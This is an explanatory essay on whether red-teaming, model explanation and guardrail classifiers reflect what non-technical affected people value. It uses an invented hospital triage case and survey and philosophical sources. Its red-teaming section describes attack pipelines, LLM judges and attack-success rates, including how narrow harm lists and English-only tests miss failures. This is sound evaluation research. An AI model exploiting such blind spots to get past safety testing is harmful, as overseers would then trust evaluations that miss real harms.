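# Do Technical Responsible-AI Methods Capture the Values of Non-Technical Stakeholders?

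## The three methods, the people affected, and what capturing their values would mean

Responsible AI usually means designing, building and running AI systems so that they do not harm people or treat them wrongly. Some of this work consists of policies, training and documents. For work on the system itself, organisations rely on three technical methods. In adversarial testing (red-teaming), testers try to make a system behave badly to find its faults. Model explanation produces information about why a model gave a particular output. Safeguards (guardrails) are rules, filters and classifiers that block, alter or escalate what a system receives or produces.

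Engineers and other specialists normally run all three methods. Most people affected by an AI system are not specialists, and some never learn that the system exists. They may still care a good deal about how it treats them, and the question is whether the three methods capture what they care about.

### What goes in, what comes out, who runs it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists adversarial testing in its glossary as *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, and defines it as an organised search for weak points in an AI system, which testers often carry out under controlled conditions and together with the system's developers. Testers give a working system inputs meant to make it fail, then record which inputs succeeded and the bad behaviour that followed. In the older form of the method, experts write the hostile prompts by hand from their knowledge of a field.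 In the automated form, a second AI model rewrites a set of starting prompts and sends the variants to the target. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a paper on adding invented personas to automated testing, gives two reasons for the shift: testing by hand is hard to scale, and it exposes the testers to a lot of harmful material.

Many AI companies run such tests themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders run them too, with less access to the model but sometimes different insights. The interviewees in *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organisations do this work, include people at outsourcing firms that test other companies' systems under contract. Before any test starts, someone has to decide what counts as a risk. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) lists the people who shape, run or respond to a test: developers,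 research scientists, regulators, product managers, the testers, the annotators who label outputs, and users.

Model explanation takes a model and one of its outputs, such as a refused loan, and produces something a person can read. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a NIST report, defines an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". This definition is deliberately broad enough to include explanations that are incorrect or unintelligible, because the report treats correctness and intelligibility as separate properties.

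*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the main techniques of explainable AI (XAI). Feature attribution scores each input by how much it moved the output. Surrogate methods, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known, use something simpler in place of the model. LIME varies the applicant's details slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to those nearby cases. SHAP takes the difference between the applicant's score and the average score and assigns a share of it to each input, such as income or late payments. A counterfactual gives a change, ideally a small one, that would have turned the refusal into an approval. Mechanistic methods examine the network to find the parts that did the computation.

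A data scientist or engineer usually runs these methods, but someone else may read the results. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, distinguishes a developer who inspects data quality or model structure, a domain expert who asks whether a prediction fits what the field knows, and an affected user who asks why an outcome occurred or what could change it.

A safeguard works while the system is in use. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) describes the dominant kind, the guardrail model, a small classifier that screens prompts and responses against a list of harm categories. In the paper's version for written policies, the classifier receives a piece of content *x* and a policy *P* = {*p*₁, …, *p*_K} of *K* rules. It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, the set *P*\* of rules that the content breaks.

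Older classifiers infer the boundary between safe and unsafe content from thousands of examples labelled by their builders, without taking written rules as input, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. The models in that announcement take a written policy as input each time they are used, and return a classification with the reasoning behind it. The organisation that builds the product chooses the policy, so a hiring chatbot can have a rule against discrimination and a school platform can have one about age-inappropriate content. The organisation also decides whether to respond to a classification by blocking the message, passing it to a person or doing nothing. Bengio and colleagues use "safeguard" more broadly, for any protective measure, including changes to a model's training. Here it refers only to classifiers like these.

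### How responsible AI came to rest on them

Ethical principles for AI came before the technical methods, and by 2021 companies, research institutes and public bodies had issued nearly one hundred sets of principles and guidelines, according to Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021) in *AI and Ethics*. Engineers could not tell what to build just from the principle that AI should be fair, and much research went into product properties that can be defined and verified mathematically, such as privacy and fairness. Zhu and colleagues thought this focus was too narrow and wanted the development process to play a larger part, including how a company gathers evidence and presents it to different groups.

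Explanation had military and legal backing early. The US defence research agency DARPA has made it a major research focus since 2016, and Europe's General Data Protection Regulation refers to it, as Jessica Newman recounts in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*. Red-teaming passed from military war games to computer security and then to AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces this history and objects that the original exercise challenged a plan's assumptions before anyone approved it, whereas many AI companies test what they have already built. President Biden's executive order on AI defined red-teaming and called for guidelines on it, as described in Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). President Trump later revoked the order, but NIST's glossary still defines red-teaming in much the same words. Guardrail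 classifiers spread because they are fast and decisive, according to Li and colleagues.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners to trace how these practices changed inside companies. In the early studies, from 2019 on, individual advocates improvised. Developers came across bias "by happenstance" or started a fairness check after a chat at the water cooler. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, in-house testing procedures and open-source toolkits in daily use, and some practitioners now adapt SHAP and LIME to the people who will read the results.

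The three methods are presumably attractive partly because they are practical. A company's own staff can run them on an existing system, on the product team's schedule, and each run produces a result they can file. Talking to patients or benefit claimants is slower, and companies that do involve users typically do so only after settling the core features.

### The parties to a deployment

In an invented example, a hospital's emergency department uses a triage assistant, software that suggests how urgently each arriving patient needs care. A model developer trained the general-purpose language model it runs on. A software vendor pays for access to that model, adds instructions, a triage protocol and a filter, and sells the result to the hospital, which uses it at the front desk. A nurse types in the patient's complaint, pulse, temperature and pain score. The assistant returns an urgency level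 and a line of reasons, and the nurse may accept the level or change it. The patient, a 68-year-old woman with stomach pain, waits as long as the level implies. Her daughter waits with her and will look after her at home.

The hospital is the deployer, since it puts the model to use on other people, and the nurse is the user. The patient and the daughter are both affected persons, meaning people whose lives the system affects. The patient is also the decision subject, the person the system helps make a decision about. The vendor is harder to classify because it develops the product but is also a customer of the company that developed the model. A multi-party deployment is a use of AI in which these roles belong to different parties, with different information and power.

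Dhar and colleagues offer people who design explanations a table of roles that shows how unequal their knowledge is. Developers have high technical knowledge and low domain knowledge, while operators such as doctors have the reverse. Auditors and other validators are in the middle on both, and subjects, such as patients, are low on both. The patient's low ratings refer to medicine and software, but she knows more than anyone about how her stomach feels and what she is afraid of. The daughter fits the table only loosely because no decision is about her, although she will live with the result.

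It is less clear who is responsible for the assistant than who uses it. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red-teaming exercises, argues that AI labs, application developers and public bodies share responsibility for making AI safe, and warns that application developers may just trust the model they have built on. If the hospital's vendor did this, it would be relying on tests that the model developer had not designed for a triage desk, and the hospital would be relying on whatever the vendor passed along.

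### Fault, harm, impact and value

A technical fault is a failure of the system to work as its developer or user intended, which is close to Bengio and colleagues' definition of a malfunction. Suppose the assistant misreads a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius, and the nurse spots the error and corrects the level within seconds. The patient is not harmed, doesn't notice the error and has no view on which temperature scale is used.

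A measured harm is an outcome that counts as bad by a standard someone chose. Suppose the hospital counts every wait of more than four hours as a harm. The same woman comes in on a crowded night with a sprained wrist, the assistant ranks her as the protocol requires, and she waits five hours. The audit records a harm even though the assistant committed no fault. She spent the time reading, felt no worse for the wait, and would have let sicker people go first.

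On a third visit, the hospital has switched the assistant off for planned maintenance and the nurse sets the order by hand, but she is sure that the computer has pushed her down the queue. This is a perceived impact, an effect that a person believes or feels the system has on them. It need not conflict with her principles. She doesn't object to software sorting patients, and only thinks that it made her wait an extra hour.

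A subjective value is something a person holds to be important. Suppose now that the patient does firmly believe a human being should hear her out before anything ranks her. She believed this before she fell ill and would believe it even if the assistant never made a mistake. She also feels no effect from the assistant, since nobody has told her that the hospital uses one.

Zhu and colleagues make a related distinction between trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, and trust, which they define as a person's subjective estimate of the probability that the system will behave as that person prefers. The estimate can be mistaken, as it was on the maintenance night, but the preference can't be mistaken in the same way. Testing the system won't reveal that preference, so somebody has to ask her or watch what she chooses. People disagree about whether a perceived impact should count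 when nothing measurable lies behind it, but a method that records only faults and measured harms excludes such impacts without any discussion of whether they should count.

### Four conditions for capture

To say that a method "captures" a concern could mean very little, perhaps only that the concern appears somewhere in a spreadsheet. The test used from here on asks for more. It is a working test made for this reference, with no standing in law or in the research literature, and it has four conditions:

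1. Someone can state the concern in the method's own terms: as a test case or a harm category, as a question that an explanation could answer, or as a rule that a safeguard could apply.
2. The people who hold the concern have a say in judging it, both whether the thing happened and how bad it was.
3. The concern survives aggregation, the rule that turns many people's judgments into one label or score. A worry that three patients in twenty share can vanish in an average.
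4. The result can change the design or stop the deployment.

One of the patient's concerns shows how much the first and last of these can differ. She grew up in a family that did not complain, and she calls severe pain "a bit of discomfort". She worries that software will take her words literally and put her behind people who speak up.

Adversarial testers can easily state that. They write fifty pairs of cases with identical pulse, temperature and history. In each pair, one patient describes the pain plainly and the other plays it down, and the testers compare the urgency levels. Suppose the understated version is rated less urgent in eighteen pairs. Then the first condition holds. Suppose the vendor also asked patients who play down their pain to judge how serious the gap is, and reported their answers separately from everyone else's. Then the second and third conditions hold too.

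The result goes into the vendor's test report. The vendor's release rule blocks a launch only for failures on a critical list, which does not include sensitivity to phrasing, and the vendor cannot retrain the developer's model. The hospital signed its contract months ago and never receives the report, so the nurse gets no warning to ask a second question when an older patient says that she is fine. The test has measured the concern, but the patient waits as long as she would have without the test. Anyone with the result and the authority to act on it could have added a simple safeguard that returns every low urgency level for stomach pain to the nurse, with a prompt to ask again.

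## Whether perceived harms should count when experts see things differently

The second condition for capture is that the people who hold a concern have a say in judging it. This assumes that their judgment is worth having, which an engineer at the triage vendor might doubt. If patients fear something that almost never happens, giving them a say could divert effort from failures that do hurt people. How serious this worry is depends partly on how much experts and the public disagree, and on whether they disagree about what AI does or about what matters.

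### How far apart the groups are

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024 for the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. The adults came from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and their answers represent only those who replied. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. The two groups hardly differed on some other questions. About two thirds of each worried a lot about inaccurate information, and 55% of the public and 57% of the experts wanted more control over AI's role in their own lives.

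*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 practitioners from universities and industry with 212 members of the public, who answered in 2025. Among the public, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of the practitioners. The sample is much weaker than Pew's because Loakman and Lin recruited through email lists, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, most respondents were European, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI, though their answers did not differ significantly from those of the rest of the group.

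Some of these questions ask for a prediction and some ask what companies ought to do, so the gaps mean different things.

| Statement | Experts | Public | What the answer depends on | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% | A prediction | McClain and colleagues |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% | A prediction | McClain and colleagues |
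| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% | A prediction, about different people | McClain and colleagues |
| I am highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% | A prediction, and how much connection matters | McClain and colleagues |
| I am highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% | A prediction, and how much fairness matters | McClain and colleagues |
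| Companies should not train on public data without explicit consent | 64% | 90% | Mostly a value | Loakman and Lin |

The truck drivers are a useful exception because the experts were the pessimists in that case. The question about personal benefit may not reveal any disagreement, since an AI researcher who expects to gain and a cashier who expects to lose could both be right.

A German study separates facts from values more clearly. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) showed 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts 15 scenarios each, drawn at random from a list of 71 that included "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Respondents rated how likely each development was within ten years, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether they would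 see it as positive or negative overall. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts' average ratings were 19 for risk, 15 for usefulness and −4 for the overall verdict. The public's were 35, −5 and −20.

Brauner and colleagues then fitted an equation for each group that predicts a person's overall verdict *V* from perceived risk *R* and perceived benefit *B*:

- Experts: *V* = −10.1 − 0.195*R* + 0.623*B*
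- Public: *V* = −3.6 − 0.361*R* + 0.703*B*

Experts need three extra points of benefit to offset ten extra points of risk, while the public needs about five. This difference explains almost none of the gap between the two groups' verdicts, although Brauner and colleagues stress it and it does look like a difference in values. Putting the public's average perceived risk and benefit into the experts' equation gives a verdict of about −20, about the same as the public's actual verdict. So on average the two groups would reach much the same conclusion if they perceived the same risks and benefits.

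The dispute may not be entirely factual, because calling something a "risk" can also express a value judgment. Someone who rates a development as high risk may mean that harm is likely, that it would be severe, or that nobody should have to accept it. The ratings may also differ because the experts were rating the risk to themselves, and a computer scientist may face less of it. Each group was more pessimistic about some harms. The public thought AI was more likely to cause loneliness and to destroy humanity, while the experts thought it was more likely to favour certain groups of people.

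People without technical training can also fail to see a harm. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 people in the US one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot, most of them modelled on real incidents. Some participants read only what the chatbot was for and were asked what might go wrong. About 27% of their answers described invented facts and 28% described poor output. Hardly anyone mentioned how developers had collected the training data, or that developers might not disclose a model's limits. One participant called AI "non biased and fact based". Almost all of these people (93%) used generative AI, so they are not typical Americans, but using it had evidently not taught them what happens before a product reaches them.

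### What the experts put first

The fullest source on expert priorities is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their ratings over three rounds. The panel thought that, without new safety measures, the most severe harms of the next five years would come from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power and false information. It gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030.

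These experts are hardly complacent and sound unlike the optimists in Pew's sample. The difference must come partly from who took part. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Among Pew's experts, 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected AI to be good for the country. Because experts differ this much, a company that defers to "the experts" is choosing some experts over others.

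The Delphi ratings also contain value judgments. The scale counts an outcome as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of global democratic collapse. If these were equivalent, a death would be worth $100,000, which few people would accept. Saeri and colleagues needed some scale to compare such different risks, and they warn that the thresholds may not match. But technical knowledge cannot determine how many deaths are as bad as the end of democracy. The experts' concerns also did not quite match their severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th by severity but 8th when the panel picked the risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have been weighing something the scale leaves out, or that some risks come to mind more easily.

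### Three reasons to count what people perceive

On most theories of welfare, how well a person's life goes depends at least partly on her own attitudes. Hedonists think it depends on how her life feels, and desire theorists on whether she gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as health and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them, but they usually put enjoyment on the list too. Peter Railton argued in *Facts and Values* (1986) that nothing can be good for a person if it would not appeal to her at all even when she was rational and well informed. If he is right, a hospital can't work out what is good for a patient from waiting times and survival rates alone.

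Hedonists and desire theorists disagree about a patient who wants a human being to hear her out before anything ranks her, but who doesn't know that the hospital uses software to do this. A hedonist would say that she has lost nothing so far, while a desire theorist would say that she already has. Desire theorists need some limit on which desires count. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger on a train and wanting her to recover. She does, but he never hears of it, and it is hard to believe that her recovery makes his life go better. The patient's wish has a stronger claim to count because it concerns how a hospital treats her. But Railton's condition that she be well informed also matters, since it protects her values much better than it protects her beliefs about software.

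A different argument is that people know things about their own lives that nobody else does. John Stuart Mill made this point in *On Liberty* (1859), and the survey by Li and colleagues gives it some support. Two of the survey's scenarios involved a lapse of common sense. In one, the chatbot overlooked Kenya while helping with a trivia quiz. In the other, it suggested a recipe containing nuts for a friend with a nut allergy. Participants foresaw wasted time and false beliefs from the quiz and bodily injury from the recipe, whether or not they had read what the chatbot did wrong. They worked out the harm from the situation, which the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know. The argument is limited, because people can know what a failure would do to them without knowing how often it happens.

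The third argument would hold even if people were poor judges of both. Those who bear a risk should have some say in it, because otherwise others are risking their lives without consulting them. Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), starts by presuming that nobody may expose another person to risk, and allows exceptions only within a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. In the Delphi study, the panel rated affected people as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk but gave most of the responsibility to developers and governments. One expert objected that affected people have too little power to reduce the risks, and that making them responsible would misplace the blame. This is a good reason not to ask patients to fix the triage software, but it doesn't justify excluding them from the decision about how much risk they should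 face.

Having a say can't mean having a veto, though, because an emergency department couldn't run a queueing system that needed every patient's consent. Hansson's view seems to require that patients help set the terms, and that the hospital can explain to those who lose out why the arrangement is still fair to them.

### How much error to accept

Philosophers of science also apply the argument from inductive risk (the risk of drawing the wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence) to experts' own work. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, observed that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we rightly want more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles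 is free of defects.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and thought that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is the right number, so the same problem arises again. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks the critics' objection to Rudner's own argument has some merit but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. They have to convert their beliefs into a form that policymakers can use. Doing so can overstate or understate the danger, and one mistake may be far worse than the other.

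Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, moved the argument to the stage before there is any conclusion to report. In one of her cases, pathologists examined slides of rat livers to find out whether dioxin causes cancer, and some of the slides were ambiguous. Counting the ambiguous slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while leaving them out makes it look safer and may lead to deaths. Her doctoral dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), had already challenged the usual view that experts measure a risk without making value judgments and others then decide what to do about it.

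The triage vendor is in the same position. Some patients' records will not show clearly whether the software ranked them too low, and whoever labels those cases will make the product look safer or more dangerous. Setting a safeguard's threshold also involves this choice, since it means deciding how much harmful material to let through to avoid blocking harmless material. Domino and Weedon (2026) argue more broadly in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that AI companies' lists of risks reflect human choices about "what to name, measure, and address".

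This shows that somebody's values have to enter into the work, but not whose. The vendor could accept Rudner's argument and still use its own values. Including the patients' values requires Hansson's premise, or something like it, that those who would be harmed by a mistake should help decide how hard to guard against it. The argument also doesn't justify believing whatever one likes. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas allows values to settle how much evidence is enough but not to replace evidence.

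### Slovic and Sunstein on the public's fears

The psychologist Paul Slovic and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have disagreed for years about whether the public's view of risk deserves respect or correction. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reported how several groups ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. Experts ranked X-rays 7th, and the League ranked them 22nd. Unlike the laypeople's judgments, the experts' closely followed annual deaths.

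When researchers asked laypeople to estimate yearly deaths, their answers were roughly in line with the technical figures, so they were evidently using "risk" to mean more than deaths. They rated a hazard as riskier if it was new, inspired dread, could kill many people at once, or was beyond the control of those exposed to it. Slovic thought that several of these were legitimate concerns that the experts' definition left out.

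Sunstein, in *Risk and Reason* (2002), blames ordinary mistakes for most of the difference. People judge a danger to be common if they can easily think of an example. When an outcome is frightening enough, they focus on how bad it would be and neglect how unlikely it is. They also overlook the dangers that precautions create. Sunstein accepts that people may reasonably care about more than the number of deaths, but he is suspicious of some of the other features of risk that Slovic emphasizes. For example, people often call a risk involuntary when it is just expensive to avoid. He wants trained officials to establish the facts and compare costs and benefits first, and then to consider the public's values.

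Recent surveys give Sunstein some support. In the German study, members of the public who thought AI risky also tended to think it useless, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among the experts. A technology can be both risky and useful, so many people may be basing both answers on a general feeling about AI, a pattern Slovic himself helped to discover. How likely people think a harm is also seems to depend on how researchers ask. Li and colleagues used concrete stories and found that most participants thought the failures and their consequences likely. In an earlier study that asked about risks more abstractly, people thought most of them unlikely. The stories may have inflated people's estimates, as Sunstein argues vivid examples can, but they may equally have corrected an underestimate.

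Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues answered Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy* (2006). They argued that moral and political outlooks shape which dangers people believe in, including when those people are experts. Officials who dismiss public fears as errors will therefore often dismiss the values behind them. Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that a false belief is false whatever outlook produced it, and that governments should respond to people's values but not to their blunders.

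Sunstein seems right about claims of frequency. If software under-ranks one patient in a thousand, a widespread belief that it under-ranks one in five doesn't change the actual rate. But factual error can't easily explain Slovic's result about yearly deaths, because the groups roughly agreed on the number of deaths and still disagreed about the risk. One can try to separate mistakes about frequency from other objections by giving people the figures and asking again. If the patient learns that nurses under-rank more people than the software does and still wants a nurse, either her objection was never about accuracy or she doesn't believe the figures. Disbelief need not come from ignorance, since six in ten of Pew's university experts had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

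### Contentment, prejudice and conflict

A more troubling objection is that people's attitudes may result from hardship. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when an unnoticed process has brought it into line with what is available. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less. If welfare is just the satisfaction of preferences, then getting people to expect nothing can improve their lives, which Elster considered a serious problem for utilitarianism.

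Amartya Sen discussed similar evidence in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), from a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. About one in forty widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in that society. Sen concluded that reports of satisfaction are a poor guide to how people are doing, and proposed looking at what they are able to do and be. Martha Nussbaum developed this into a list of central capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's environment. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes women in India who had put up with violence or unequal pay as part of a woman's lot. Some of them came to see things differently once they had other options.

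The patient who calls severe pain "a bit of discomfort" resembles the respondents in that survey. Her case undermines the inference that people who don't complain haven't been harmed. Adaptation makes deprived people complain less, so when they do complain there is, if anything, more reason to listen. A developer who cites adaptive preferences as a reason to discount objections has the argument backwards. Adaptation does count against the common practice of treating a low number of complaints as a sign that a product is doing well.

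Telling poor people that they do not know what they want risks arrogance. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), tries to limit that risk by questioning only preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that bad conditions helped to form, and that the person would probably give up under better ones. Even then, she recommends deliberating with the person rather than overruling them.

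Some preferences deserve suspicion because of what they are about. For example, a patient may be upset that the software let an immigrant go in ahead of her. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), John Harsanyi, a utilitarian who generally wanted to respect people's preferences, excluded those that come from malice, envy, resentment or sadism. On his view, the length of her wait still counts, but her resentment of the immigrant doesn't. Somebody has to decide what to exclude, though, and they can easily exclude too much, as when officials in Amsterdam dismissed welfare claimants' objections to a screening algorithm as emotional. It helps to ask for the reason behind an objection before classifying it, because a patient may be just as angry about being put behind someone less ill as about being put behind a foreigner.

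Affected people also disagree with one another. One patient wants a nurse to hear everyone out, and another wants the queue to move. Neither counting perceptions nor giving way to whoever feels most strongly can settle this. T. M. Scanlon's *Preference and Urgency* (1975) describes a man who would gladly go without decent food to build a monument to his god. Others may owe him help with food, but it does not follow that they owe him equal help with the monument, however much more he wants it. Scanlon suggests comparing how urgent the interests at stake are by a standard that people with different tastes could accept. On that approach, a fear of dying unseen in a waiting room would outweigh a dislike of waiting. It would be much harder to compare one patient's wish to be heard by a human with another's extra hour in pain.

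### Perception as evidence and perception as harm

A patient's feeling that something has gone wrong can matter in two ways. It may be evidence of a harm, or it may itself be the harm. Distinguishing the two makes much of the argument between experts and the public easier to follow, because a patient may suffer just as much even after experts show that the feeling is not good evidence of a harm.

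The value of perceived harms as evidence depends on whether people feel wronged more often when something has in fact gone wrong. Suppose the software ranks 2% of patients too low, and 30% of them feel that something is wrong and complain, as do 10% of the patients it ranked correctly. In a thousand patients, there will be 6 justified complaints and 98 unjustified ones. Although most complaints are unjustified, about 6% of the people who complain are victims of an error, compared with 2% of all patients, so a reviewer who begins with the complaints will find errors almost three times as fast as one who picks records at random. She will miss the 14 of the 20 errors that drew no complaint, so she also needs to check some patients who said nothing, particularly from groups who tend not to complain.

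None of this applies when fear or humiliation is itself the injury. The woman who was certain that the computer had pushed her down the queue was there on a night when the hospital had switched it off. Her belief is worthless as evidence about the software, but she spent hours feeling that a machine had slighted her. Whether the software harmed her depends on the definition of harm. Shelby and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues cite, treat an algorithmic harm as a bad experience that results from deploying and running a system. She had the bad experience. It's less clear that it resulted from running the system, since the system was off, though she would not have had it if the hospital had never bought the system.

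The US Supreme Court faced a version of this question in 1983, in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy*. After the accident at Three Mile Island, residents argued that regulators had to consider how restarting the plant's other reactor would psychologically harm people living nearby. The Court was willing to assume that health includes psychological health, but it ruled against the residents because the environmental statute covered effects of changes to the physical environment, and a risk of an accident is not such a change. The ruling concerned one statute and leaves the moral question open. Although Sunstein is impatient with mistaken fears, he treats fear as a real harm to the people who feel it. He would first try to relieve it with information, and would consider reducing the risk itself if that failed and the benefits were large enough.

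Unlike fear, humiliation can be defined without reference to what a person feels. Avishai Margalit's *The Decent Society* (1996) defines it as treatment that gives a person a sound reason to think that someone has injured her self-respect. A person can therefore feel humiliated without such a reason, or have the reason without the feeling. Telling the woman that the computer was off might cure her sense of insult, but it would do nothing for a patient whom the staff really had treated as a number on a screen, even if she was used to it and took no offence.

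Counting only felt distress would also reward concealment. A hospital could eliminate its patients' fear of the triage software by never telling them about it. The patient who wanted a person to hear her out would go home calm, even though the hospital had done what she objected to.

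## Adversarial testing and how it decides what counts as harm

Adversarial testers can look for harms before the software reaches the hospital, rather than waiting for a patient to complain, and they can repeat the search thousands of times. But they have to decide beforehand what to look for, and that decision explains much of what the method misses.

### A test from start to finish

*Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which presents a toolkit for testing AI agents, is a good example of current practice. A test starts from a harm taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm the test should detect. The toolkit's taxonomy has more than a dozen categories, including bias, toxicity, illicit activity, misinformation and leaks of personal information.

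The testers then write prompts, generate them or take them from existing collections. The toolkit draws on sixteen datasets with about seven thousand harmful prompts. An attack method rewrites each prompt to make the system more likely to comply. The system responds, and a judge decides whether the response is harmful. The judge may be a person, a classifier or a language model with written instructions. The toolkit stores the prompt, the rewritten version, the response and the verdict. It then calculates the attack success rate, which is the number of responses that the judge called harmful divided by the number of attempts.

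Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function *J* that takes a response *R* and the original prompt *P*, and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. For *n* attempts, the attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR = [*J*(*R*₁; *P*₁) + *J*(*R*₂; *P*₂) + … + *J*(*R*ₙ; *P*ₙ)] / *n*

"Success" means the attack succeeded, so a low rate is good. Testers, unlike patients, choose their prompts to cause trouble, so a rate of 5% doesn't mean that one patient in twenty will come to harm. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the rate as an estimate of how often a defined population of attacks would produce behaviour that really is undesirable. *J* only approximates the standard for what is undesirable, and that standard can itself be a bad one. In their deliberately silly example, a test that counts a response as undesirable if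 it contains the word "hibiscus" could be perfectly accurate and have nothing to do with safety.

They conclude that two success rates are worth comparing only if the quantities behind them are comparable and each rate measures its quantity well. *Securing the AI Agent* applies a less strict standard and treats the rate as comparable across models. That is reasonable when the prompts, attacks and judge stay the same, but then the same omissions make every model look safer.

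*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that adversarial tests stop as soon as harmful content appears, without following what people do with it. This omission matters a lot for a triage assistant, because the words "low urgency" are harmless in themselves but the wait that follows can harm the patient.

### A harm that is not on the list

Suppose the triage vendor's taxonomy has four categories: insults, leaks of other patients' records, encouragement of self-harm, and advice on getting hold of drugs. Its testers run 400 prompts, each containing a patient's complaint and something meant to provoke one of these harms. The judge labels 20 responses harmful, a rate of 5%. In another 120 responses, the assistant gives a patient too low an urgency level because she played down her pain. None of the four categories covers this error, so the judge scores each of these responses as 0 and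 the rate stays at 5%.

The vendor then builds two more versions and repeats the test.

| Version | Responses with a listed harm | Other responses that rank a patient too low | Reported rate | Rate if the list included under-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 120 | 5% | 35% |
| Second | 20 | 300 | 5% | 80% |
| Third | 4 | 300 | 1% | 76% |

The third version looks five times safer than the first, although it ranks far more patients too low. In this example, an attentive reader might notice these failures in the transcripts. In practice, when a category is missing, usually nobody writes prompts for it either, so the failures don't appear in the transcripts.

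Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that automation can make the search through a fixed list of harms more thorough, but can't reveal that the list is too short. Gaikwad compares the problem to the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. Manufacturers calibrated it mostly on light-skinned people. The calibration was sound for the people it included, but the device missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

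Gaikwad also ran a small experiment, putting the same 75 harmful requests to an open-weight model in English and five other languages. None of the English requests drew an unsafe response, while 35 of the 375 others did. This supports the argument only indirectly, because all of these harms were already on the list and English-only testing had missed only the failures in other languages. Software also translated the requests and judged the responses, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba results. Still, a hospital with patients who speak Bengali or Tagalog has good reason to distrust an unsafe-response rate based on English prompts.

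Developers can extend an incomplete list of harms as reports of real incidents come in, and Gaikwad accepts that this works to some extent. But incident databases draw mainly on English-language news, so harms are added sooner if their victims can attract a journalist's attention. If a patient is harmed but tells everyone she is fine, the harm goes unreported.

### Four datasets and their definitions

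Test builders have taken many of their categories of harm from a few public datasets published between 2022 and 2024. These datasets are now outdated as tests of what models can do, but their definitions of harm have stayed in use longer than the models they were built to test.

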